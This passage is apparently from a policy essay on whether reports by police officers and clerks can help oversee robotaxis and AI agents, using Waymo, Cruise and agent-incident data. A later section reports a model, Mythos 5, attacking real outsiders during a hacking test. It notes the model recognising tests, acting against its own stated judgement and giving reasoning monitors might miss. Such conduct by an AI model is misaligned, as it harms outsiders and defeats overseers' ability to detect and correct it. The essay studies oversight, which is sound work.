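Researchers proposed better report forms in 2026, but mostly for companies. Sidhu and colleagues compared existing designs and drew up their own template. A clerk with a suspicious application could provide almost none of the following details. The European Commission's draft form has fields for a product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. A proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology adds technical documents about the model, and the OECD's framework covers how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted.

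Pustozerova and colleagues go further, drawing on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when somebody attacks an AI agent, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a page it reads. Their list includes what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, the tools it used, its permissions and its messages to other agents. They argue convincingly that investigators need these details because an agent's failure can develop over many steps, and a single input and output may not explain it. But only the operator or developer can supply this information.

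The clerk's report is still needed because automatic monitoring misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Most of those people were presumably customers and engineers. Officials' reports may matter more when agents misuse a public service, since a developer's monitors can record a model producing a licence number without detecting that no such licence exists.

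The most practical solution is to split the report in two. The Commission's form for serious incidents already works in stages. It starts with simple questions such as "What went wrong with the system?" and requires a definite cause only in the final report. A clerk could complete the first stage in a few minutes by attaching the evidence already preserved and explaining what was wrong with it and how they knew. The clerk should mark any suspicion that AI was involved as a suspicion. Whoever receives the report could then decide whether it justifies asking a company for the technical details.

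That company may have little time to preserve the details. The AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if someone compromises an agent gradually. If a clerk waits until the end of the year to report a batch of odd applications, the logs for the first ones may already be gone.

The form's designer also has to decide how to count incidents. If all 40 caseworkers in the earlier example reported their share of one agent's 400 false claims, that could count as one incident, 40 or 400. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. The simplest approach would be to let every caseworker report separately and have the receiving office group the reports later, since the office can merge duplicates but can't recover reports that staff didn't send because a colleague had already reported the agent.

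A reporting channel that is easy for clerks to use will also be easy to abuse. Pustozerova and colleagues' experts worried about leaks of confidential data and attacks on the reporting system itself. For example, a company could use an agent to submit hundreds of false reports about a competitor. Restricting the form to verified government accounts would prevent most of this, and officials would be much easier to verify than the general public.

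## From reports to regulatory action

A police officer who reports a robotaxi or a clerk who reports an AI agent's false application can't make the developer change the software. The report has to go to a body with stronger powers or more expertise. That body has to sort urgent reports from those that can wait, look for patterns across reports, and choose a remedy.

### The arithmetic of a fleet

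Finding patterns matters more with software because many copies of an agent share the same faults. Suppose a human driver makes 20 trips a day and commits a particular violation once in every 1,000 trips, or about once every 50 days. If 1,000 robotaxis each make 20 trips a day with a software fault that causes the violation at the same rate, the fleet commits it about 20 times a day.

Few of those violations will reach a regulator. In this invented example, officials see 1% of them, recognise 80% of what they see as violations, trace 90% of those to the company, and report 20% of the ones they trace. The number of reports per day is

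20 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.0288.

The first report therefore takes about 35 days on average, and by then the fleet has committed about 700 violations. Under the same chain, the lone human driver would be reported about once every 95 years.

If officials reported 80% of the violations they traced, the first report would take about nine days. It would also take nine days if they saw 4% of violations instead of 1%, which is a good reason to use cameras. Improving the other steps would help less. Perfect recognition would shorten the wait only to 28 days, and perfect tracing to 31.

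The real wait could easily be longer. If reports arrive independently, there is more than a one in three chance that 35 days will pass without one. The reporting rate might also be much lower than 20%. At 6%, the median rate Hazell and Shakir found across studies of drug reactions, the average wait would be nearly four months.

A larger fleet shortens the wait for the first report but doesn't reduce the number of violations before it. With five times as many cars, the report would arrive in about a week, still after about 700 violations.

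### Which report to read first

In California, officers can do some of the sorting by marking a notice of noncompliance for priority review. The mark shortens the company's deadline for forwarding the notice, but the DMV memo explaining the procedure sets no deadline for the department's review.

Officers see only single incidents, so the regulator should sort their notices again by how badly each incident could have ended and how soon another car with the same software could repeat it. A robotaxi that enters a closed lane and drives slowly past a road crew causes less damage than one that scrapes a parked van, but the report about it is more urgent because the next crew may be standing in the car's path.

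Priority marks will also lose their value if officers use them too often. Inspectors in King County disagreed about the same kitchens, so police departments will probably disagree about what counts as a danger. The DMV could compare how often each department marks its notices and send examples to any that mark nearly all of them or none.

### Finding the pattern

Sorting records by place reveals some patterns, as San Francisco's parking tickets show. Electrek (2026) reports that Waymo's cars received 577 tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at another and 288 on a stretch of Drumm Street. Together those are about 15% of the company's tickets in the city since January 2025. Sorting by offence reveals others. Maxwell reports that 2,038 tickets, about a quarter, were for using spaces intended for particular vehicles such as tour buses.

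Electrek takes the clusters as a sign that the software keeps making the same choice at certain busy pick-up points. That is probably right, but parking officers may also patrol those streets more often.

Companies are harder to compare when nobody knows how far their cars drove or how many violations officials missed. Drug regulators have the same problem, because they receive reports of side effects without knowing how many patients took each drug. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio, which Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis described in 2001. It compares the mix of side effects reported for one drug with the mix reported for all the others.

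For robotaxis, let *a* be the number of reports about one firm that concern a particular fault, such as entering closed construction lanes, and *b* the number of all other reports about that firm. Let *c* and *d* be the same counts for every other firm. The ratio is

(a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)).

Suppose 12 of 60 reports about one firm concern construction lanes, compared with 5 of 250 reports about other firms. The shares are 20% and 2%, a ratio of 10. If the share had been the same for every firm, about three of the firm's 60 reports would have concerned construction lanes.

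A common screening rule from drug safety requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared score of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The example's chi-squared score is about 27, so the regulator should investigate, but it shouldn't conclude that the firm's cars are ten times as likely to enter a construction lane. The firm might be the only one that drives on freeways, where many of the closures are.

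The ratio is useful when one company's cars are more conspicuous than the rest. If officers report everything that company does twice as readily, *a* and *b* both double and the ratio stays the same.

But a burst of reports about something else can hide a fault. If a police department started a campaign against blocked lanes and sent in another 240 reports about the firm, only 12 of the firm's 300 reports would be about construction lanes. The ratio would fall from 10 to 2 even if the cars behaved the same way at roadworks. A fault shared by all the firms would also go unnoticed, because the ratio would be close to 1.

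A more basic problem in California is that there are hardly any companies to compare Waymo with. The California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, although the paper gives other counts elsewhere. The DMV could instead compare Waymo's reports from before and after a software update, or from different cities.

Reports about software agents are harder to act on when the clerk can't tell which company's model filled in a form. An office that receives reports like this would first have to group them by what they share, such as an identical false licence number or the same odd wording, and then look for the company.

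### Why a count is not a rate

Software agents best illustrate what report counts can't show. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, for public accounts of AI agents that failed or had security weaknesses. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records.

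The researchers' main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Somebody suffered actual harm in 81 of them, or 24%. This share depends heavily on who publishes, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone. Of the 336 records, 75 came from one security research website, and none of those involved actual harm. Without that website the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

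Comparing types of agent is even more misleading, because the records for each type tend to describe different kinds of events. Of the 83 records about AI assistants, 76 describe weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, usually before anyone was hurt. More than half of the records about fully autonomous agents describe attacks or failures in real use. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but we can't conclude that from the fact that actual harm occurred in 8% of the assistant records and 54% of the fully autonomous ones.

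Kumar and colleagues say the registry can't be used to calculate failure rates or rank companies. It doesn't count the times an agent worked properly, and a single record may cover one victim or thousands. The same limits apply to notices about robotaxis.

Regulators can still use reports to decide what to test. The registry contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, such as an agent deleting data by mistake, and 87 of these caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these failures with InjecAgent, a published safety test for agents. All 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker who plants instructions for the agent to find. An agent could pass every case and still delete a customer's records when no attacker is involved. Regulators can see this gap without knowing how often agents fail.

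### Waymo on California's freeways

In November 2026, California banned a robotaxi company from freeways over a problem that was by then six months old. The ban is the state's most important action against a robotaxi company since the notices began.

- 18 May 2026: Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami that month, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).
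- June: Waymo filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, as Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.
- Late July: Waymo resumed freeway rides after software updates.
- 5 November: Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame.
- 6 November: A Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, in which California Highway Patrol cars hold back traffic while a crew clears a hazard.
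- 11 November: The DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state.
- 17 November: The ban became public. Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard", even though Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's reason, that the cars kept entering zones where people were working. It was sensible to act on the risk rather than wait for a car to hit a worker.

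There is no public evidence that an officer's notice of noncompliance played any part in the ban. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the traffic-break incident contributed to the order, but Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* found no report of a citation. The Highway Patrol also said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident. A notice goes to the manufacturer, so if that statement was complete, the officers had not sent one by then.

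The incident became widely known through a passenger's video, which had more than 3.3 million views by 17 November. A local television station had shared it the day before the DMV issued its order. The timing suggests that publicity may have contributed to the order, although the department gave the construction zones as its main reason. Reporters haven't explained how the DMV learned about Route 101. It could have heard from the road crew, the police, Waymo or a notice that nobody has mentioned. The department could make this clear by publishing its sources whenever it restricts a permit.

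The officers did well on the road. Several moved their patrol cars to close the gap that the Waymo was heading for, and it went back into line. They improvised this without speaking to the company's remote staff.

### School buses in Austin

Austin's school district uses cameras to detect traffic violations automatically. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and cameras on the district's buses record cars that don't.

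- August to November 2025: The cameras recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars in about 13 weeks of term.
- October 2025: NHTSA opened an investigation after news coverage of a Waymo that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta.
- 20 November 2025: The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. It said that five of the passes had occurred that month, after Waymo told the district it had changed the software. Waymo kept operating.
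- December 2025: Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over the fault. The recall was a software update, which the company said it had finished by 17 November.
- January 2026: The district had by now counted more than 20 passes, including some after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, opened its own inquiry.

The cameras avoided most of the losses in the earlier arithmetic because they recorded any vehicle that passed and its number plate, without anyone having to recognise a driverless car or decide whether a report was worth the trouble. This gave the district a consistent count that it could show to Waymo and to federal investigators. Even so, the federal investigation began with a video from another city, and one clip on the news may reach a national regulator faster than nineteen good records from one school district.

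Officials can also use a steady count to judge whether a repair has worked. Nineteen passes in 13 weeks is about three every two weeks. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of two weeks of normal term without a pass would have been about 5%, so the district could tell fairly quickly whether the fault was still there. Its police said that about 98% of drivers caught once were not caught again, and that Waymo's software did not seem to be learning in the same way.

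That comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because a fleet passes far more school buses than one driver does, but it is still a reasonable complaint about the remedy. A ticket usually changes the driver's behaviour, while the recall was supposed to change every car at once and evidently did not do so completely.

### The Cruise video

In 2023 the DMV had to decide what to do about Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco, while relying partly on Cruise's own account of a crash.

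- August 2023: Days after the state's utilities regulator allowed Cruise to expand to round-the-clock commercial service, its cars blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet.
- 2 October: A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet.
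- 3 October: Cruise met the DMV and showed it video of the crash. The department later said that the video had ended at the first stop. Cruise said that it had shown the whole recording.
- 13 October: The DMV obtained the full video, having learned about the dragging from another government agency.
- 24 October: The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a human driver. In January 2024, a law firm Cruise hired to review the episode reported that connection problems had interrupted the video in some meetings with officials, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and did not find that employees had intended to deceive regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000.

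Whichever account of the October meeting is right, the DMV depended on the company to explain the most important fact, the dragging. A second source corrected the DMV's understanding within days. Police and firefighters at the scene may not have seen the dragging, but they could record what witnesses described, where the first impact seemed to have occurred and where the pedestrian lay. A gap of 20 feet between those two places would have given the regulator a reason to ask for the rest of the video.

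Roadworkers, passengers and police were present at Waymo's freeway incidents and could describe them independently. A regulator is in a much weaker position when an agent's mistake, such as failing to update a benefits claim, leaves no trace outside the company's logs.

### Choosing a remedy

In August 2023, the DMV's rules allowed it to suspend or revoke a permit but nothing milder, so it had to negotiate the cut to Cruise's fleet. According to the California State Assembly paper, the department had acted against only two companies since it first authorised testing, Cruise and Pony.AI. A Pony.AI test car had hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021.

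Since April 2026 the DMV has been able to restrict a permit without suspending it, as it did with the freeway ban. The ban takes the cars off the roads where the DMV found the hazard but lets Waymo keep operating on ordinary streets. The main drawback for riders is longer trips.

The freeway ban may not address the whole problem, because city streets also have roadworks and police cordons. A car that can't recognise a closed freeway lane may have trouble with a closed street, although lower speeds make a mistake there less dangerous. MyNewsLA reports that Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations before they return to freeways. The DMV would do well to ask for the same evidence about the streets where the cars still drive.

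A lasting remedy depends on finding the cause, which usually takes data from inside the car. Federal investigators traced Pony.AI's crash to tiny rounding errors, which the software could misread as a mismatch in the car's location. The self-driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. An officer could not have identified that cause from the damaged signpost. The recall covered three cars, and the investigators accepted the company's correction.

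Waymo's freeway and school-bus corrections were less successful, which suggests that regulators should treat a company's announcement of a fix as a prediction and check it. How long the check takes depends on how consistently officials report violations. In the invented example, reports arrived at a rate of 0.0288 a day. A regulator would need about 104 days without a report to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the fault was as common as before. If officials reported 80% of the violations they traced, 26 days without a report would be enough.

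Waymo could supply better evidence than an absence of reports. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. Those tests could show how the cars respond to closed lanes, with less risk to road crews. The DMV could choose some of the test sites so that Waymo doesn't test only the kinds of closure it has prepared for.

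### Lessons from fusion centres

More reports don't always help the people who receive them. After the September 2001 attacks, American states and cities set up fusion centres, where local, state and federal officials pool information about possible threats. A police officer who noticed something suspicious could pass it to a centre, where federal staff could turn it into an intelligence report for Washington.

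In 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published an inquiry into this work. The subcommittee examined 610 draft reports that Department of Homeland Security staff at the centres had written over 13 months. The department cancelled 188 of them, nearly a third, including one about two men in a fishing boat near the Mexican border who avoided eye contact. Of the 386 unclassified reports it did publish, only 94 had any connection with terrorism, and more than a quarter of those seemed to duplicate a faster FBI system.

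The department called the inquiry outdated, inaccurate and misleading, and said the investigators had refused to look at relevant intelligence. Joe Lieberman, who chaired the subcommittee's parent committee, also rejected the inquiry's main conclusion. Supporters of the centres argued that reporting to Washington was only part of the centres' work, and that the centres helped local police in ways the inquiry had not counted.

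The last objection is a fair defence of the centres, but not of the reports. Federal reviewers had to read and cancel hundreds of drafts, and some published reports appeared months after the events they described. The harm went beyond wasted time, because some drafts recorded activity that the US constitution protects.

A notice about a robotaxi should be far more useful than a report about a suspicious fisherman, because the officer has seen specific conduct that a traffic law forbids, the car has a number plate, and the company's data can confirm or contradict the officer's account. A clerk's report that an application "looks like AI" is much more like the fusion centres' reports, because using AI usually breaks no rule and most such suspicions may be wrong. Offices that collect reports about software agents should therefore require each report to identify a specific fault, such as a licence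 number that doesn't exist, and exclude general suspicions about who or what wrote the form.

### Who reads the reports

Heavy workloads affect regulators as well as frontline officials. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch oversees companies with 36 permits to test with a driver and six to test without one. The branch now also receives notices, as well as reports of crashes, system failures and immobilised cars. The paper went to the legislators who oversee the department, but it doesn't give the number of staff who will read these notices and reports.

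Suppose the DMV received 200 notices a month and each took three hours to handle, including the time to request and watch the video. The DMV would need four full-time staff, each working 150 hours a month. With only one person, the backlog would grow by 150 notices a month, and a report about a dangerous fault could wait behind dozens about awkward parking unless someone sorted the notices first. Software could group similar notices, but a person would still have to decide which company to challenge.

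Federal regulators have more reports to review. Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, about 18 a week, and the agency also receives complaints about ordinary cars. Its investigations can be slow. In 2023 it opened one into Cruise cars that braked too hard, and it closed that investigation in August 2024 after a software recall.

NHTSA showed signs of strain before the recent growth in robotaxis. In 2023 the transportation department's inspector general found that the agency's defect investigators were missing their own timeliness targets. In February 2025, news reports said that federal job cuts had removed three of about seven people in its office for vehicle automation safety. The agency may have hired more since then, so these reports are a poor guide to its staffing in late 2026, but they show that a national regulator can have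 very few specialists in a technology that is spreading quickly.

Nobody has a comparable duty to read reports about software agents from every public office. Kumar and colleagues run a registry of agent failures, but one curator made or settled the initial decisions and a second person checked them. The researchers have no power to demand a company's logs. They also add a record only if an online source supports it, and they had set aside 52 leads without one. A clerk's confidential note about a false licence number would not qualify until somebody published an account of it.

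## Whether field reporting works as a layer of oversight

An oversight layer is one of several safeguards, each of which should catch some of what the others miss. A developer tests an AI agent before releasing it, and the developer or operator then monitors its logs. Reports from police officers, inspectors and clerks could form another layer. To be worth having, these reports must reveal some faults that testing and monitoring miss, but they don't need to cover most violations.

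The argument for field reporting has five premises:

1. Some violations appear first in the field and not in testing.
2. Officials can notice and trace enough of them.
3. Officials will report them at a useful rate and without much bias.
4. Somebody who receives the reports can act in time.
5. Field reporting misses different faults from those that developers' testing and monitoring miss.

The argument depends on all five. Even excellent reports achieve nothing if nobody acts on them, and a powerful regulator gains little from reports that repeat what the developer has already told it. The evidence is much better for driverless cars than for software agents.

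### Faults that survive testing

Testing has missed serious faults in driverless cars. During San Francisco's blackout, for example, requests for help overwhelmed Waymo's staff. Testing one car at one junction would not have revealed this problem, because it came from a whole fleet depending on a limited number of people.

The company may still know about a violation before any official does, since its cars record what they do. But it may not recognise the violation in the recording, or accept that a repair has failed. In Austin, the school district had to tell Waymo that its cars were still illegally passing school buses after a software change.

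Testing can miss faults in software agents too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour of one Anthropic model appeared only after testing, when staff were already using it under monitoring. Long tasks on a network had been hard to test properly in a short time.

However, the developer's own monitoring caught this behaviour. There seems to be no well-documented case of a public official being the first to find a new kind of fault in a software agent. Invented legal citations come closest, because courts have found so many of them, but most of these probably came from people using AI to help them write, not from agents. Public offices may not have dealt with many agents yet, or they may have missed the faults.

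### How many reports are enough

One usable report can be enough to start an investigation, so the chance of getting at least one matters more than the share of violations that officials report. In the earlier invented example of a robotaxi fleet, officials saw, recognised, traced and reported only 0.144% of violations. If every violation has that chance, the probability of at least one report after *n* violations is

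1 − (1 − 0.00144)ⁿ.

With very patchy reporting, the chance of detecting a fault is about 13% after 100 violations, 50% after 480 and 94% after 2,000. Even reporting this patchy will therefore probably reveal a fault that a fleet repeats every hour, but it will almost certainly miss one that causes ten violations a year.

The formula overestimates how often officers will report violations they are badly placed to see. If a fault appears only on empty roads at three in the morning, 2,000 violations may produce no report. Officers also can't easily tell that a car has left the area its permit covers. The company's location data would show this far more reliably than extra patrols.

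Experiments on recognising AI-written text suggest that most officials would do little better than guess at whether a software agent wrote an application. This is a smaller problem than tracing the source, because a clerk who finds a nonexistent licence number doesn't need to know what wrote it. The clerk can usually correct one application by contacting the applicant, but the evidence that connects it with a hundred others may be in the logs of the company that hosts the model. The method for searching those logs has worked in a laboratory, but no public office is known to have used it.

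### Useful and fair reports

Doctors and nurses fail to report most harmful drug reactions, and police officers have even less reason to report a robotaxi. Still, a few dozen entries in the San Francisco Fire Department's log gave the city evidence to take to the state. Officials can use sparse reports to raise a concern even when they can't use them to measure how common a problem is.

Bias is a more serious problem, because officials could issue more notices to a company with conspicuous cars than to a competitor whose cars drive the same way. A regulator can reduce the effect of this bias by using notices only as a reason to request the cars' data, and basing any restriction on that data.

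In a public office, a biased report usually harms the applicant, while the company that built the agent loses nothing. Even if each report had to name a specific fault, a clerk could still check some applicants' papers more closely than others. Software should therefore do the checking where it can check every application in the same way.

### Acting in time

A field report comes too late to prevent the violation it describes, so the recipient has to act before the same fault harms somebody else. California's DMV took Waymo's cars off freeways within a week of a new incident in a work zone, but that was about six months after the first such incidents. A company that knows about a fault can often act much sooner by pausing a service or changing the software.

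More reports won't help if the recipient doesn't act on them. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes how Arkansas, Idaho and other states automated decisions about care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Housebound patients lost much of their help. They complained early, but nobody acted on their complaints until civil liberties and legal aid lawyers sued. Those systems were not agents, but an agency could ignore its caseworkers' reports about an agent just as easily.

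A software agent can submit hundreds of applications before anyone reads the first report. The office can hold those applications, but it has no similar safeguard against its own agents if they can close claims or stop payments without approval. A manager who can switch those agents off is more useful than a regulator who reads about the problem a month later.

### When safeguards miss the same faults

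Suppose a developer's testing misses 20% of faults and field reporting misses 50%. Out of 100 faults, testing leaves 20. If the two safeguards' misses are independent, meaning that a fault which escapes testing is no more or less likely than any other to escape officials, officials catch half of the 20 and ten remain:

0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%.

But if officials miss all 20 faults that testing missed, field reporting adds nothing, because testing had already caught the 50 faults that officials catch. In the best case, officials catch all 20.

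Field reporting is therefore useful to the extent that it catches the 20 faults that testing missed, and its overall miss rate of 50% is a poor measure of this. Officials who caught only ten of the 100 faults would be as useful as officials who caught 50 independently of testing, if testing had missed all ten.

Developers and officers are likely to miss different problems with driverless cars. A developer tests the situations it has thought of, while officers see whatever happens, including blackouts and crowds after fireworks. Officers also don't depend on the car's sensors. If a car fails to recognise a fire hose, its log of recognised objects will omit the hose, but a firefighter will notice when a wheel rolls over it.

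Tests and field reporting tend to miss the same rare faults. A fault that appears once in many millions of miles is unlikely to occur in a test and equally unlikely to occur in front of a police officer. Field reporting probably adds most for faults that are common on real streets but absent from the tests.

Karanicolas gives a software example of a company checking for the wrong thing. Several American states used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The company's audits looked at accuracy, which was about the same for Black and white defendants. An outside investigation in 2016 found that the program tended to overestimate the risk for Black defendants and underestimate it for white defendants.

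An outsider found what the company's audit had missed by asking a different question. But a judge who saw one score at a time could hardly have noticed the pattern, so the example is better evidence for analysing many cases together than for relying on each official's alertness. Some errors, such as a false but believable income on a benefits form, can also get past both the developer's monitoring software and the caseworker.

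### Agents that recognise tests

Evidence from real use is more valuable if agents behave better when they recognise a test. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, shows that this is a serious possibility.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model took unauthorised action against real people outside the exercise. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off, so that rate doesn't predict how often an agent would misbehave at a licensing office.

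*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 attempted a serious attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and another newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did.

This looks like a large improvement, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise that someone might be testing their conduct. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the change came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Hiding the tester's identity is also difficult. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* mentions an agent in an isolated environment that worked out the institute's name despite measures to prevent it.

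An agent filling in a real benefits form has less reason to suspect a test, so its conduct there may be better evidence of how it normally behaves. It may also have more opportunity to misbehave there. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack in the simulations, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm to anyone. An agent like that might behave well in a tightly controlled test and badly on a public website with weaker controls.

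The incident also gives officials reason to doubt that an agent's answers predict its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often continued an attack in situations where it said, when they asked it separately, that the attack would harm real people. Similarly, an agent could correctly tell a caseworker that it may not invent a missing income figure, and then invent one.

Monitoring can fail for a related reason. In a separate incident, Anthropic judged that its monitoring software would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's reasoning wrongly presented its actions as acceptable. A clerk never sees that reasoning. If an agent submits a made-up licence number, a clerk who checks the official register will find it missing, however the agent justified it. This is probably the best reason to think that officials and developers would miss different faults.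 It no longer holds if the clerk accepts the agent's explanation instead of checking the register.

But UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute's own security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, so the incident is not a success for field reporting. All the follow-up experiments also involved cybersecurity exercises, and agents that renew parking permits may behave quite differently. The experiments give no reason to think that robotaxis recognise tests, so for cars the case for field evidence rests on the unexpected conditions they encounter.

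### Police patrols and fire alarms

Regulators can look for violations or wait for somebody to complain. Political scientists have long debated this choice in the US Congress's oversight of government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called the two approaches "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight.

In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, they make it easier for citizens and interest groups to find problems and complain, for example by giving them access to information or the right to go to court. According to Magazinnik's summary of the theory in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, legislators prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the monitoring and legislators get credit for fixing what voters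 care about. Congress may therefore have agencies under control even when it seems to do little patrolling.

One weakness is that people who sound alarms usually want something. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that they are by definition groups affected by an agency's decisions, so their reports aren't necessarily credible. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, examine when a legislator can still learn from such reports. Anyone who sends a report could lie, so the legislator has to consider whether the sender has a motive to. A report is easier to believe if the sender is known to want what the legislator wants, would be penalized for lying, or went to some expense to send it.

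A field report also needs somebody to act on it. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew much less about why individual legislators intervene than about the procedures that let them. Agencies can adapt too. Magazinnik cites the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter, who argues that they use procedural rules to their own advantage and often get to move first.

Later research has also questioned how rare patrols are. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite several studies in which congressional committees spent considerable resources on monitoring agencies. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) found that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. The effort seems worthwhile, since Feinstein concludes in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do. Congress evidently hasn't found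 fire alarms sufficient, though they may take fewer resources than patrols.

Field reporting falls between patrols, in which a regulator looks for violations itself, and alarms, in which it waits for others to complain. Police officers do patrol, but mostly for other things, and the regulator waits for their notice as it would for a complaint. Their reports give it some of the credibility of a patrol, while its workload stays closer to that of handling complaints.

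An officer's report should be fairly believable by Lupia and McCubbins's tests. Officers sign notices with a badge number, risk their jobs if they lie, and usually gain nothing when a company is punished. Frontline officials aren't always neutral, though. A firefighter whose engine a robotaxi has just blocked is an affected party, and a city that wants more power over robotaxis might encourage its staff to report them.

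The theory also implies a drawback to making reports easier. An officer who spends half an hour on a form probably thinks the incident was serious, so the regulator can treat the effort as a sign of seriousness. A one-minute form will produce more reports, including more trivial ones. The easier form is still the better choice because the main problem at present is probably too few reports, but the regulator will have more sorting to do.

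### Other ways to watch AI agents

Regulators have four main alternatives to reports from frontline officials. The table compares them in general terms, and a particular scheme could do better or worse.

| Source of evidence | Coverage | Speed | Cost to the public | Privacy | Dependence on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline officials' reports | Whatever officials happen to see | Hours to weeks | Low per report, but takes time from other duties | Usually limited to one incident | Low for noticing, high for finding the cause |
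| Mandatory operator data | Potentially every trip or task, but only events the rules define | Immediate to quarterly | Low to collect, higher to check | Can reveal passengers' journeys or customers' conversations | Very high |
| Fixed cameras | Everything at a few places, for a few kinds of violation | Fast | High to install, low per record | Records everyone who passes | Low |
| Specialist inspectors | A few agents in depth | Usually slow | High | Inspectors can limit what they collect | Moderate, because they need access |
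| Public complaints | Wide but very uneven | Fast if a video spreads, otherwise slow | Low to receive, high to sort | May expose bystanders or rivals' secrets | Low |

Operator data has by far the best coverage, and for a violation with no visible effects, it may be the only evidence. But an operator can report only what it finds. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems, and disclosed three in July 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of records. Staff came across them in August while preparing files for an outside reviewer, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

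The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. To its credit, it disclosed its mistake, but a regulator that relied only on the first search would have had an incomplete list without knowing it. The outside reviewer's request for files led to the discovery before the reviewer had examined anything. A police department that asks a robotaxi company about one missing notice could similarly lead the company to discover something it had missed.

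Cameras work best for a violation that is easy to define and happens in predictable places, such as passing a stopped school bus. A city that put cameras everywhere would record a great many people to watch a few thousand cars. For software agents, the nearest equivalent is an automatic check on every filing, such as a search for invented court cases. It has the same strengths and reveals much less about bystanders than a street camera.

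Specialists can understand faults that patrol officers can only describe, but there are few specialists, so choosing their targets well makes a large difference. Karanicolas reports that when the US Environmental Protection Agency tested a system for choosing which sites to inspect under a federal waste law, the system improved the detection of violations by 47%. Field reports could similarly help direct inspectors of AI agents, even if there were far too few to measure how often violations occur.

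Public complaints cover places and hours that officials don't, and the passenger's video of a Waymo at a traffic break reached millions of people. But complaints also depend on who has a camera, who has a grudge and which company is in the news. A regulator can reasonably investigate a complaint, but should want better evidence before restricting anyone.

Driverless cars are probably best overseen by requiring companies to submit data and checking it against officers' reports, with cameras for a few dangerous violations. The data provides coverage, and the reports make it harder for a company to leave things out. For software agents at public offices, automatic checks should come first. Clerks' reports are more useful for problems that no check covers yet.

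### Whether it deserves officials' time

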